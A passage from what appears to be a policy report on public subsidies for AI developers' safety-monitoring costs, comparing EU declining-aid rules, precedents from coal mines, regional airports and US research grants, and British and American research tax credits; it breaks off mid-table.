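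The European Commission's *Directrices comunitarias sobre ayudas estatales en favor del medio ambiente* (2001), the Spanish text of its environmental aid guidelines, let governments give operating aid for waste management and energy saving. The aid had to be indispensable, and it could cover only the extra production costs compared with the market price of the product or service. Governments could choose between two schedules:

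- Declining aid could cover up to 100 percent of the extra costs in the first year, but had to fall in a straight line to zero by the end of the fifth year.
- Flat aid could cover up to 50 percent of the extra costs for up to five years.

The Commission's starting point for industrial waste was that the polluter pays, but it accepted aid when a country's environmental rules went further than the EU's and that country's companies temporarily lost ground to foreign competitors. It wanted the aid to be temporary, and normally declining, so that prices would come to include the cost of environmental protection within a reasonable time.

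New guidelines in 2008 kept the five-year limit and the choice of schedules for energy saving, according to a comparison by the European Commission (2008). Under the notification form in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1147/2008* (2008), governments had to subtract the benefits of the energy saved and any investment aid for the same plant, and to list the rate of declining aid for each year.

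The European Commission's *Guidelines on State aid for environmental protection and energy 2014-2020* (2014) replaced the 2008 rules, and the 2022 guidelines, the source of the extra-cost method, later replaced the 2014 ones. A government therefore cannot use the old five-year rule as a legal basis for new aid, and the rule never covered AI safety.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on regional State aid* (2021) still require some operating aid to decline. Aid for the specific difficulties of small and medium-sized companies in the EU's poorest regions must fall over the life of the scheme. The requirement does not apply to aid for thinly populated areas or the EU's most remote territories, where handicaps such as distance are permanent. Monitoring AI agents is also a lasting cost, but the comparison is a weak argument for permanent aid, because developers chose to make the product that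 creates the cost, whereas an island's remoteness is not a choice.

### A constant cost

The table applies both schedules to the earlier example of €15 million a year in extra safety work, assuming the cost stays the same for five years. It includes two versions of declining aid because "zero by the end of the fifth year" could mean that the company receives nothing in year five or nothing after year five.

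| Aid in € million | Flat 50 percent | 100, 75, 50, 25, 0 percent | 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Year 2 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 12 |
| Year 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Year 4 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 6 |
| Year 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 37.5 | 37.5 | 45 |

The choice between the two declining versions is worth €7.5 million to the company, so a scheme should state the rate for every year.

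Flat aid and the schedule that reaches zero in year five pay the same total, but more of the declining aid arrives early. At a discount rate of 8 percent, with payments at the end of each year, the declining aid is worth €32.2 million at the start, compared with €29.9 million for flat aid. The company also has to replace another €3.75 million each year as the aid declines, instead of €7.5 million all at once when flat aid ends. If it cuts back its monitoring when the rate falls to 50 percent, officials have two years' warning before the payments stop.

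Declining aid is weakest in the first year, when the company pays nothing and has no financial reason to look for a cheaper method. The company can also get more aid by doing work earlier. If it does €5 million of testing in the first year instead of the fourth, it receives an extra €3.75 million. This might be welcome for research, since early safety work reduced the risk more in Gan's model. But companies can't do next year's monitoring early, because the conversations haven't happened yet.

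### A cost that doubles every year

A falling percentage does not guarantee falling payments. The next table applies the schedule that reaches zero in year five to an extra cost that doubles every year.

| € million | Extra cost | Aid rate | Aid | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15 | 100% | 15 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 30 | 75% | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Year 3 | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Year 4 | 120 | 25% | 30 | 90 |
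| Year 5 | 240 | 0% | 0 | 240 |
| Total | 465 | | 97.5 | 367.5 |

The government pays €97.5 million instead of €37.5 million, and its annual payment doubles even though the aid rate halves. Flat aid of 50 percent would cost the government €232.5 million.

Payments can rise even as the subsidy rate falls, if costs grow fast enough. When the rate drops from 100 to 75 percent, the payment rises if costs grow by more than a third. For the drop to 50 percent, the threshold is growth of more than half, and for the drop to 25 percent, costs must more than double. Such growth is possible in this industry. Anthropic's compute costs almost quadrupled in a year, although the extra cost of safety need not grow as fast.

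A cash ceiling solves the budget problem. Let *C* be the extra cost in a given year, *r* the aid rate for that year and *K* the ceiling. The government then pays whichever is smaller:

aid = min(*rC*, *K*)

If the yearly ceilings equal the payments in the constant-cost example (€15 million, €11.25 million, €7.5 million, €3.75 million and zero), the scheme can cost at most €37.5 million. If costs double every year, the ceilings would limit the aid to 37.5 percent of the extra cost in year two and about 3 percent in year four.

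The percentage is still necessary in case costs fall, as they did for Anthropic's classifiers. If the extra cost dropped to €5 million in year two, a 75 percent subsidy would be €3.75 million, while a fixed payment of €11.25 million would give the company more than twice what it spent.

Once a company reaches a subsidy ceiling, it gets nothing for doing more. A developer whose user numbers grow tenfold may need far more monitoring, which the subsidy would no longer encourage. The European Commission sees an advantage in fixing the amount of regional operating aid in advance, because companies then have a reason to control their costs. Where costs are hard to predict, it suggests combining the fixed amount with clawback.

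A scheme must also specify when the five years begin. Suppose each new monitoring system counts as a separate project with its own five-year schedule, and a developer starts one every year, each costing €15 million a year. From the fifth year on, the developer has five projects running at a total cost of €75 million a year, of which the government pays €37.5 million. The company therefore receives a permanent subsidy of 50 percent, even though each grant ends on time. Renewing a single project every five years and restarting the schedule at 100 percent has the same effect. For small companies in the poorest regions, the regional guidelines require aid to keep falling even when a government extends an existing scheme. An AI safety scheme would need a similar rule, with one schedule for each company.

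### What has to change before the aid ends

A schedule controls what the government pays but does nothing by itself to make the company continue. Let *c* be the annual cost of the extra safety work, *v* what the work brings the company through sales, lower insurance premiums or fewer incidents, and *p* the penalty it can expect for stopping. Without aid, a company that looks only at its own finances continues if

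*v* + *p* ≥ *c*

At the start, a well-targeted scheme funds work that the company would not do without the aid. For the work to continue after the aid ends, its cost has to fall, someone else has to pay for it, or the law has to require it.

The overhead of Anthropic's two-stage classifier fell to about 1 percent, and few companies would need a subsidy for a cost that small. But officials cannot know in advance which costs will fall this far. Research into cheaper methods might lower costs, while a subsidy for day-to-day monitoring mostly pays for more monitoring.

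One option in the 2008 rules for renewable energy let governments cover the gap between the cost of the energy and its market price, but only until the company had written off the cost of the plant in its accounts. That limit suits a wind farm, which costs a lot to build and little to run, but a power station that burns wood has to keep buying fuel. If aid for such a plant was going to exceed the investment in it, the European Commission required evidence that the cost of its energy would still be above the market price after the write-off. Monitoring AI agents is closer to running the wood-burning plant, because most of the money goes on ongoing compute and wages.

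Customers could take over the cost if they came to value safer models. Suppose they pay nothing extra in the first year and €3 million more each year after that. The company's shortfall over the first five years is then 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3 million euros, which matches the aid paid under the schedule that falls from 100 to 20 percent. From year six, customers cover the whole cost. A straight-line schedule fits only if outside income grows this steadily. If customers never pay more than €6 million a year, the company is short €9 million a year once the aid ends.

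Insurers might contribute by charging less to companies that monitor their agents. This is most plausible for fairly common losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, because fewer claims save the insurer money. It is much less plausible for a catastrophe, because the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit and it has little reason to pay for preventing harm beyond that.

A legal duty is the most dependable of the three. The 2008 guidelines included investment aid for companies that met a future EU environmental standard early. A large company could receive 15 percent of the extra investment cost if it finished more than three years before the standard took effect, 10 percent if it finished between one and three years before, and nothing if it finished later. Small companies could receive 25 and 20 percent for the same two periods. The aid stopped because the standard was about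 to become mandatory, and companies then had to meet it at their own expense.

A government could do the same for safety work by adopting a duty that begins in year six and reducing the aid until then. It would no longer have to guess whether customers will pay. In 2001 the European Commission made one exception to its rule against aid for meeting EU standards, allowing small and medium-sized companies some investment aid in the first three years after a new standard. A government couldn't adopt such a duty where politics blocks regulation, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel believe it does in the United States.

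If none of these changes happens, the safety work may stop when the subsidy ends after five years, even though the public would still benefit from it. That could be a bad time to stop, because the models in use by then will probably be more capable than those in use when the scheme began.

### End dates, reviews and renewal tests

Legislators can limit a subsidy in several ways. A fixed end date, often called a sunset clause, stops the payments on a set day unless somebody extends them. A review clause only requires an evaluation by a set day. A renewal test allows an extension if the recipient or the government shows that certain conditions hold. Required co-funding makes the recipient pay part of the cost for as long as the aid lasts.

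| Rule | What happens if nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | Aid stops | Useful work may stop with it |
| Review clause | Aid continues | Politicians can ignore a critical review |
| Renewal test | Aid stops | A company gains by appearing dependent |
| Required co-funding | Aid continues for part of the cost | The aid has no end |

EU environmental policy has used renewal tests. In 2001 the European Commission accepted some exemptions from environmental taxes for ten years. A government could then apply again, and the Commission would consider the environmental results. For one kind of renewable energy support, a 2008 form required governments to show that the aid was essential to keep the technology viable, did not overcompensate producers, and did not discourage them from becoming more competitive.

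The first and last of those conditions are hard to satisfy together. A developer has a good case for renewal if it can show that its monitoring would end without aid, but it loses that case once it finds customers willing to pay for monitoring. A company that understands this will not look very hard for customers. Officials could reduce the problem by relying on evidence the company does not control, such as the price of compute or what its competitors pay for without aid. They could also renew aid only at a lower rate, so that a company gains less each time by appearing dependent.

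Co-funding is useful evidence because a company that pays half the cost presumably sees some value in the work, unless it has relabelled spending it already planned. The old flat schedule combined co-funding with an end date. The tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would also end on a fixed date. A fixed end date is better than a review clause alone, because the credit's supporters would have to win a vote to keep it.

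### Why a government may not keep to the end date

A government can announce a firm end date for a subsidy and still extend it when that date arrives. Economists call the underlying problem the soft budget constraint, a term the Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced around 1980 in his work on state-owned companies in socialist economies. A company's budget constraint is hard if it must cover its costs from its own income, and soft if it expects someone else to cover its losses, which gives its managers less reason to avoid them.

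This can happen even when the funder is entirely sensible. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that a lender may do better by putting more money into a bad project than by abandoning it, because the first loan is already spent. The lender would have preferred never to fund the project, but the borrower applied expecting a second loan.

Suppose a developer's aid is about to end and the developer warns that it will stop its extra monitoring. Renewing the aid at 50 percent would cost the government €7.5 million a year. If the monitoring stopped, the expected harm to the public would be €20 million a year. Refusing is the better choice only if the government thinks there is less than a 37.5 percent chance that the developer would really stop. If the expected harm were €1 billion a year, a 0.75 percent chance would justify paying. The more valuable the safety work is to the public,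 the harder it is to believe that the government will let it stop.

A frontier developer is also in a stronger bargaining position than the companies Kornai studied. Their managers could warn that the whole business would close, but closure would have hurt them too. A developer can drop one safety programme, keep selling its models and save €15 million a year, though this might damage its reputation.

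A subsidy's end date affects a company's behaviour long before it arrives. The European Commission warns in its regional guidelines that the prospect of aid may encourage complacent or unduly risky behaviour. Suppose a redesign costing €10 million would cut the annual cost of monitoring from €15 million to €5 million. A company that expects to pay for the monitoring itself would recover the €10 million in a year, but it would recover nothing if it expects the government to keep covering the whole extra cost.

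Declining aid makes these confrontations smaller. When the rate falls from 75 to 50 percent of a constant €15 million, a company that stops the work in protest also loses the €7.5 million it would still have received. At the last step, from 25 percent to zero, it has no remaining aid to lose, but the dispute is over only €3.75 million. If costs doubled every year and there were no ceiling, the last step would add €60 million to the company's bill in year five, so the pressure to renew the aid would be greatest just when it was supposed to end.

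Giving an outside body control over renewal can also help. An EU government that wants to extend aid outside the exemptions needs approval from the Commission, which is further from the lobbying. The Commission's 1994 guidelines temporarily allowed aid to help companies adapt to environmental standards. In 2001 it withdrew this permission for large companies, noting that businesses had had seven years to prepare. But the Commission was restricting other governments' spending and would not have had to explain a closed programme to voters itself. It has also approved extensions, including the one for Invest-NL.

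Companies also have reason to distrust a schedule, because a new government may cut the aid early. A developer that fears this will hire testers on short contracts or not at all. Setting aside the full €37.5 million at the start would reassure the developer and make clear that no more money is available.

The legal duty in year six would do the most to make the end date believable, because the monitoring would be more likely to continue if the government refused to renew the subsidy. In the example, a 50 percent chance that the monitoring stops means an expected harm of €10 million a year, more than the €7.5 million cost of renewal. If a duty with serious penalties cut that chance to 10 percent, the expected harm would fall to €2 million, less than the cost of renewal, and the government could reasonably refuse.

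## Did time limits end dependence in other industries?

Coal mines, regional airports and small research companies have all received recurring public money under rules meant to limit it. The limits came closest to succeeding with European coal. Germany and Spain ended their subsidies for coal production at the end of 2018, when they closed nearly all the mines that had received them. Regional airports were supposed to manage without operating aid by 2024, but the smallest will probably keep it with no end date. American research grants end on schedule, but a company can win new ones for decades.

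The pattern suggests that governments keep to a deadline when they want the subsidized activity to stop, and extend it when they want the activity to continue. If so, they would probably extend time limits on safety aid, because the public needs safety work for as long as companies run dangerous models.

### Regional airports

The EU banned operating aid for airports before it tried setting a deadline for ending it. Many regional airports depended on the aid even though the EU's 1994 and 2005 guidelines did not allow it, according to EUbusiness' *Aviation Guidelines on state aid to airports and airlines* (2014). By early 2014 the Commission had 28 investigations open, many of them into operating aid that airports had already received.

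The European Commission's *Guidelines on State aid to airports and airlines* (2014) replaced the ban with a ten-year transition. From April 2014, governments could pay part of the operating losses of airports with up to 3 million passengers a year. Each airport needed a business plan for covering all its operating costs by the end of the transition. The Commission suggested raising charges, cutting costs or attracting new airlines. It could also approve operating aid paid before 2014, up to the full amount of the losses, so airports that had broken the old ban did not necessarily have to repay anything.

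The cap depended on an airport's average yearly operating loss from 2009 to 2013. If that loss was *G*, the most it could receive over ten years was

0.5 × *G* × 10 = 5*G*

An airport that had lost €1 million a year could therefore receive €5 million in total. The Commission chose 50 percent because an annual loss that falls in a straight line from €1 million to zero over ten years adds up to about €5 million. If the loss stayed at €1 million, the airport would lose €10 million and have to find half of it elsewhere. Governments normally had to fix the sum in advance and could not increase it later, which was meant to prevent a soft budget constraint.

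Airports with up to 700,000 passengers had easier terms. They could receive 80 percent of the old loss for five years, or €4 million in the same example, and the Commission would then reassess whether they still needed special treatment. So the rule was weakest for the airports that depended most on aid. In 2017 the Commission stopped requiring governments to notify it of operating aid for airports with up to 200,000 passengers, and let them cover all of those airports' operating losses with no end date.

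The European Commission's *Support study for the evaluation of the rules for operating aid* (2020), written by outside consultants, used data from 68 airports in 11 countries. The consultants expected every airport with more than 700,000 passengers, and most of those with between 200,000 and 700,000, to cover their operating costs by 2024. They thought only 38 percent of the airports with fewer than 200,000 passengers were likely to do so. They also concluded from earlier research that smaller regional airports seem to need some lasting public support to survive.

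These were forecasts, and the survey ended before the pandemic sharply reduced air travel. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check of the 2012 State aid modernisation* (2020) singled out aviation as an area where Covid might make the conclusions less reliable.

In July 2023, nine months before the deadline, the Commission extended the rules by three years to 3 April 2027, according to European Sources Online. The extension also covered the special terms for the smallest airports. The airline association ERA summarised the Commission's reasons as the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By March 2025 ACI EUROPE, the airports' association, was again asking for more time in *EU’s 2027 deadline for operating aid puts regional airports at risk* (2025).

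Later evidence gave the lobby some support. Bianchi, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Support Study for the Revision of the Guidelines on State Aid*, found that only about 54 percent of the regional airports they sampled covered their costs in 2024. Airports with more than 700,000 passengers were more likely to do so, but the number of passengers needed to break even was reportedly rising. According to CMS's *Publication by the European Commission of the Evaluation Support Study* (2026), the researchers also found no structural improvement in profitability since 2014 and thought full cost recovery by 2027 was unlikely.

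In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would end aid for some airports and make it permanent for others. The table combines the 2014 rules with the draft as described in CMS's *Draft new European Commission Guidelines on State aid in the aviation sector* (2026).

| Passengers a year | Operating aid under the 2014 rules | Operating aid under the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200,000 | 80% of the old loss for five years, then a review; exempt from notification since 2017 | Allowed with no end date |
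| 200,000 to 500,000 | 80% for five years, then a review; extended to April 2027 | Allowed with no end date |
| 500,000 to 700,000 | 80% for five years, then a review; extended to April 2027 | Allowed until April 2032 |
| 700,000 to 1 million | 50% for ten years; extended to April 2027 | Allowed until April 2032 |
| 1 million to 3 million | 50% for ten years; extended to April 2027 | Not allowed after April 2027 |

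The new block exemption would allow the permanent aid in the first two rows. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mulls stricter state aid rules for aviation amid sustainability push* (2026), the Commission would treat airports with up to 500,000 passengers as generally not viable without public support. In 2014 it expected every airport except those providing a public service to cover its operating costs within ten years.

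The new guidelines were still a proposal in September 2026, when *EU to restrict public funding for small regional airports* (Corry, 2026) described them. The Commission plans to adopt them in the first quarter of 2027. If it does, the deadline will have worked, three years late, for airports with 1 to 3 million passengers.

Erfurt airport in eastern Germany is an example of what happened at smaller airports. It received €11.6 million in operating aid between 2015 and 2024, according to *EU billigt Finanzhilfen für Flughafen Erfurt* (2026), or roughly €1.2 million a year. In June 2026 the Commission approved another €6 million, which covers January 2025 to April 2027, according to CMS's *The European Commission has authorised operating aid for Erfurt Airport in Germany*. That is about €2.7 million a year, more than double the earlier rate before adjusting for inflation. The state of Thuringia,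 which pays the aid, says it will reduce the payments as traffic grows. But Erfurt had only 314,108 passengers in 2025, so it would no longer face a deadline under the draft.

One airport can't represent all of them, and the pandemic makes the results hard to interpret. More airports might have become self-sufficient by 2024 without it. But the smallest airports were in difficulty earlier. The Commission exempted them in 2017, and even before the pandemic its consultants expected most of them to miss the target.

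It is also unclear how much operating aid airports received. CMS reports that governments notified few cases to the Commission because the caps were based on old losses, which made the rules very hard to apply. A small number of approvals therefore doesn't show that few airports needed money. Governments could also fund airports through the exemption for tiny airports or by paying them to provide a public service, and some may have given aid without permission.

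The Commission did sometimes refuse aid. According to CMS, it did so in two cases involving the duplication of an unprofitable airport, Gdynia in Poland and Zweibrücken in Germany. Zweibrücken lost its passenger flights in 2014. Both were near larger airports, Gdańsk and Saarbrücken respectively, which made refusing easier because closing the smaller airport would not cut off the region.

### Coal mines

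In December 2010 the EU's member states, acting through the Council, adopted a decision on aid for uncompetitive coal mines. Governments could keep covering a mine's production losses only if the mine had a plan to close by 31 December 2018. The total aid a country paid also had to fall in steps from its 2011 level:

| By the end of | Minimum reduction from 2011 | Most that a country paying €100 million in 2011 could still pay |
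|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 25% | €75 million |
| 2015 | 40% | €60 million |
| 2016 | 60% | €40 million |
| 2017 | 75% | €25 million |

If a mine missed its closing date, the government had to recover all the aid it had paid during the closure plan. An airport that failed to break even was supposed to stop receiving aid, but it did not have to return what it had already received.

Earlier limits on coal aid had not lasted. Rules from 1993 called for aid to decline and expired in 2002. The regulation that replaced them, which allowed some aid to keep mines open as a source of energy within the EU, expired in 2010. Both times, governments agreed on new rules and kept paying, so the industry, with much the same companies, continued past two deadlines before it reached the third.

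The difference in 2010 was that Germany, the country with the most at stake, had already decided to end subsidised mining. In 2007 the federal government, the two mining states, the mining company RAG and the miners' union had agreed to do so by 2018. The agreement included a 2012 review that could have reopened the decision, but parliament removed that clause in 2011. The Commission had wanted all subsidised mines in the EU to close by 2014, but Germany successfully pressed for 2018.

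Germany phased out its hard-coal subsidies on schedule. The last hard-coal mine, Prosper-Haniel in Bottrop, stopped production in December 2018. The mining company RAG avoided compulsory redundancies by moving miners between pits and offering early retirement. German power stations kept burning imported hard coal, so the government could end the subsidy without reducing the electricity supply, which must have made the phase-out easier.

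Spain's government cut coal subsidies by more than 60 percent in 2012. Miners responded with a long strike and a march to Madrid, but the government did not give way. In 2016 the European Commission approved €2.13 billion for the closure of 26 Spanish mines, covering production losses as well as social and environmental costs. Nearly all of Spain's remaining mines closed by the end of 2018, although the state-owned company Hunosa kept one pit in Asturias open to supply its own power station.

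The deadline ended aid for producing coal, but public payments continued after mines closed. The 2010 decision lets governments pay for "exceptional costs" of closure, such as early retirement and cleaning up old sites, until the end of 2027. German miners who lost their jobs late in the phase-out could draw state-funded adjustment payments for several years before their pensions began. Spain gave older miners early retirement and promised its mining regions new investment.

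Germany will also have to pump water out of its old mines indefinitely to protect drinking water. This was the one running cost that had to continue, so Germany looked for a permanent source of income instead of relying on a declining subsidy. Since 2019, a foundation created during the phase-out has paid for the pumping from its investments, mainly shares in Evonik, a chemicals company that used to belong to the RAG group. If the foundation ran out of money, the government would have to pay.

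The closures are easy to verify, but the effect of the EU rule is less certain. Germany had chosen its date three years before the Council did, and cheap imports would have put pressure on the mines in any case. The rule probably made the decision harder to reverse. A later German government that wanted to keep a mine open would have had to recover the aid and get new permission from the EU.

Poland's experience is a reason not to give the rule too much credit. Poland relies on its own coal far more than Germany or Spain did, and in 2021 its government agreed with the unions on mine closures that stretch to 2049. It has since paid large subsidies towards the mines' losses while they reduce their output, despite the 2018 end date.

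Transport & Environment (2019), an environmental campaign group, cited the coal closures as a precedent for ending aid to airports. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the coal aid paid for closing mines, whereas the airport aid was meant to keep airports open until they could support themselves. A government that wants its airport to survive can't copy the coal schedule unless it has found another source of funding.

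### Repeat research grants

The US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme limits each award but puts no general limit on how many a company can win. Congress created it in 1982, and large federal research agencies must spend a set share of their outside research budgets on it. A company first wins a small award, Phase I, to test an idea. It can then apply for a larger one, Phase II, to develop the idea over about two years. After that, the company is meant to find customers or private investors.

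Some companies instead start again with a new idea, and a few have won hundreds of awards. Critics call them "SBIR mills". Each project ends on time, but the company keeps receiving money from the programme, much as a developer would if it started a new five-year subsidy schedule with every monitoring system.

In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, studied SBIR competitions at the US Department of Energy, where officials rank the applicants and fund those at the top. Companies just above the cut-off should be similar to those just below it, so a difference in their later results is good evidence of the award's effect. An early award of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent and increased its patenting and revenue. Howell concluded that the money helped because companies used it to build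 prototypes, which investors could then judge.

The larger Phase II award, of about $1 million, had no such effect on venture capital, although it led to somewhat more patenting. Companies also benefited less from winning the more awards they had already won. One would expect this if the first grant solves a problem, such as an untested technology, and later grants mostly pay a company that has learned how to apply.

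The evidence on first awards is strong for companies near the cut-off but weaker for the best applicants, who would have won anyway. The finding on larger awards is less reliable. Many early winners never applied for Phase II, some because they had already found private money, so the comparison leaves out some of the programme's successes.

A later study of the US Air Force found clearer signs of dependence. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong compared two kinds of SBIR competition. In conventional competitions, the Air Force described the technology it wanted. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, where companies could propose anything they thought might be useful. The researchers again compared companies just above and below the cut-off.

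Winning an open award made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to win ordinary defence contracts outside the programme, and it increased patenting. A conventional award had no measurable effect on any of these, but it made the company more likely to win another conventional SBIR award.

That looks like dependence, though a government might not mind. If the Air Force needs a specialised sensor that nobody else will buy, a company that develops sensors for it year after year could be a good supplier. The programme's mistake would then be describing a permanent customer relationship as temporary help for a start-up. The study measured patents, investment and contracts, which are poor guides to whether the Air Force got research it could use.

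Congress has tried to discourage repeat winners without banning them. A 2022 law set tougher standards for companies that win many awards. Companies with more than 50 early awards in five years had to turn at least half of them into Phase II awards. Those with more than 50 Phase II awards in ten years had to average at least $250,000 in sales or outside investment per award. Companies that fell short could still win up to 20 early awards from each agency in the following year.

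In 2025 Senator Joni Ernst proposed a much firmer rule, a lifetime limit of $75 million per company. Opponents argued that it would exclude experienced companies whose work the armed forces needed. Congress had not resolved the dispute when the programme's legal authority lapsed on 30 September 2025. The lapse stopped new awards both to first-time applicants and to companies that had already won hundreds, regardless of whether they depended on the programme.

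### Does the purpose of the activity explain the difference?

| Case | Did governments want the activity to continue? | What the rule limited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and Spanish coal, 2011–2018 | No | Aid to each mine and each country | Production aid ended on time |
| European coal before 2010 | Mostly yes | Aid under each set of rules | New rules replaced the old ones |
| Small airports | Yes | Aid to each airport | Extended, and likely to become permanent for the smallest |
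| Airports with 1 to 3 million passengers | Yes | Aid to each airport | Likely to end three years late |
| Small research companies | Yes | Each award | Awards ended, but companies could win more |

The cases fit the hypothesis fairly well. Coal is the best test because the outcome changed within one industry. Governments replaced the deadlines while they wanted domestic coal, but Germany and Spain kept to a deadline after they stopped wanting it. Poland still wanted domestic coal and kept subsidizing it.

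The larger airports are an exception. Governments want them to stay open, but the Commission still intends to end their operating aid, probably because many of them can earn enough from airlines and passengers to manage without it. So a time limit can work even if the activity continues, as long as someone else will take over the cost. The smallest airports have neither an intended closing date nor enough customers, and their time limits have worked least well.

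Three industries are too few to prove any of this, and they differ in other ways. The pandemic gave the Commission a good reason to extend the airport deadline, while the coal deadline passed before the pandemic began. SBIR is an even weaker test because its rules limit only projects and have never set a deadline for companies.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

Safety work such as monitoring and testing is most like the airports, because it needs to continue for as long as dangerous models are in use. A finite research project is closer to a single SBIR award. Howell's results suggest funding an untested method once and being more sceptical of companies that have already won many grants.

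A frontier developer can take over the cost far more easily than a small airport can. Between 70 and 90 percent of an airport's costs are fixed, according to the European Commission, so an airport that loses half its passengers still has to pay for most of its runway and staff. A developer's monitoring costs rise as customers use its models more, but so does its revenue. On the earlier assumption that 5 percent of compute goes on safety, Anthropic's safety compute came to about 3 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Replacing Erfurt airport's current aid would require each passenger to pay about €8.50 more, and some would presumably fly from Leipzig instead.

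An end date for a frontier developer's subsidy should be easier to enforce because the company would survive it, so the government would have no equivalent of a local airport or mining town to rescue. But the developer could still threaten to drop the subsidised safety work, which an airport can't really do because it has nothing to sell without its operations.

The airport method of setting caps would also work less well for a fast-growing AI developer. An airport's losses from 2009 to 2013 were a poor guide to what it needed ten years later, and a developer's past safety spending would be an even worse guide to its future needs.

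Small independent testing companies are much more like the airports and the repeat SBIR winners. If a government agency is their main customer, they may have no other income when a grant ends. In that case, the government would have to choose between losing the tests and renewing the funding when a five-year limit expired, and the record of the small airports suggests it would renew.

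## How do Britain, the United States and world trade rules treat the same costs?

Governments outside the EU have more freedom to pay a developer's safety costs. A British ministry can approve its own subsidies if it follows certain principles, and the United States has no general law against subsidies. Both countries also give tax relief for research, which covers some safety work but not daily monitoring or routine tests. World trade rules matter less, because governments wrote them mainly for goods.

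### Britain's Subsidy Control Act

Britain replaced EU state aid law with the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which took effect in January 2023. Its definition of a subsidy is similar to the EU's, but public authorities check their own subsidies against seven principles and do not need permission before they pay. A competitor who disagrees can challenge the subsidy in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which can order the authority to recover the money.

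Two of the principles matter most for running costs. Principle C requires a subsidy to change the recipient's behaviour in a way that would not happen without the money. Under Principle D, a subsidy should not normally compensate a company for costs it would have funded anyway. These principles serve much the same purpose as the incentive effect and the counterfactual in EU law. In the earlier example of a €50 million safety bill, a British ministry would also calculate the extra costs at about €15 million.

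The Act sets no general cap on the share of costs a subsidy can cover, but another principle limits a subsidy to what is necessary. A ministry could therefore pay the full €15 million if the extra work brought the developer no benefit. The limit could be much lower if customers would pay for some of the work.

The government's guidance on the Act advises caution about subsidising ongoing costs, because a business would normally pay its day-to-day expenses itself. An authority that wants to cover them has to explain why the company would not pay them itself. But the Act has no separate category for operating aid, and it does not require such aid to decline or end after a fixed period.

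Small sums are exempt from most of these requirements. An authority can give a company up to £315,000 over three financial years as "minimal financial assistance" without assessing it against the principles. As in the EU, companies under common control share one allowance. This amount is negligible for a frontier developer.

Before giving a large subsidy, the authority must request a report from the Subsidy Advice Unit, part of Britain's competition regulator. Regulations from 2022 set the threshold at £10 million, with a lower one for sensitive industries such as steel, and made referral optional between £5 million and £10 million. The government later consulted on changing these thresholds, so they may have changed. The unit normally has 30 working days to report on how well the authority has assessed the subsidy, but it cannot veto the payment.

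This is much faster than a full EU investigation but a weaker defence against the soft budget constraint, because the ministry that fears losing a developer's monitoring would itself decide whether renewing the subsidy was lawful. A competitor could sue, but would have little reason to do so if it hoped for a similar subsidy.

### British research relief

A developer could get money more easily through the tax system. Since April 2024, most British companies have claimed a single research credit worth 20 percent of their qualifying costs. The credit is taxable, so at the main corporation tax rate of 25 percent it is worth 15 pence after tax for each pound of qualifying costs. It covers staff, and since April 2023 companies have also been able to claim for cloud computing and data licences.

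A developer that spends £8 million on researchers and £12 million on rented compute for their projects would get a credit of £4 million, or £3 million after tax. It could receive most of this in cash even if it made a loss. A cap linked to payroll taxes limits these cash payments and could affect a company with few British employees and a very large compute bill. Small loss-making companies that devote at least 30 percent of their spending to research can get up to about 27 pence per pound of research spending.

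To qualify for the credit, a project must seek an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty that a competent professional could not easily resolve. The credit usually falls outside subsidy control, as a general research credit does in the EU. It has no annual budget, so its cost to the government depends on how much companies claim.

Companies can also combine the credit with a grant. If a ministry pays half the cost of a £10 million research project, the company can still claim the credit on the full £10 million, which is worth another £1.5 million after tax.

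### Tax relief in the United States

Congress can subsidise an industry or a single company by passing a law and providing the money. States also compete for data centres with tax breaks. A bill from Senator Bernie Moreno would limit this competition. It would charge data centres a tax equal to the full value of any state or local incentive they receive, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). The bill would not apply to other kinds of subsidy.

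Two federal tax rules already lower the cost of research in any industry. Section 174A of the tax code, which Congress added in July 2025, lets companies deduct domestic research costs in the year they incur them. Cowx explains in *Bad breaks* that, from 2022, companies had to spread these deductions over five years. At a 21 percent tax rate and a 5 percent discount rate, spreading the deductions reduced the value of deducting $100 from $21 to about $18.64.

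Companies could always deduct routine running costs immediately, so for three years the tax code treated the wages of a researcher inventing a new filter slightly worse than those of an employee operating the old one. Section 174A removed that disadvantage without giving research an advantage over routine work.

The research credit in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code gives research a tax advantage. It covers wages, supplies and payments for the right to use other people's computers. Under the simpler of two methods, a company receives a credit of 14 percent of its research spending above half its average for the previous three years. An adjustment to stop companies from benefiting twice reduces the rate to about 11.1 percent, the bottom of Cowx's range.

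If a developer spends a steady $20 million a year on qualifying research, half of that is above the benchmark and the credit is worth about $1.1 million, or 5.5 percent of its spending, compared with 15 percent in Britain. Cowx adds that companies generally need taxable income to use the credit, although some small businesses can set it against payroll taxes. A large developer that makes a loss has to save the credit for a later year, so it gets little help from the credit while it depends on investors.

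In both countries, research to make a model more powerful can qualify for relief on the same terms as research to control it, so the safety tax stays roughly the same. Under these rules, a company gains nothing by relabelling capability research as safety research, but it does gain by describing routine work as research.

### Research or routine testing

To qualify for the American credit, a company must be developing or improving a product, process or software, using the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science. "Substantially all" of the activities, which Treasury rules define as at least 80 percent, must be part of a process of experimentation. Section 41 excludes routine testing for quality control, research after commercial production has begun, social science, and work done outside the United States.

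No tax authority or court appears to have applied these tests to frontier AI safety work. The table shows the likely results.

| Task | American credit | British credit |
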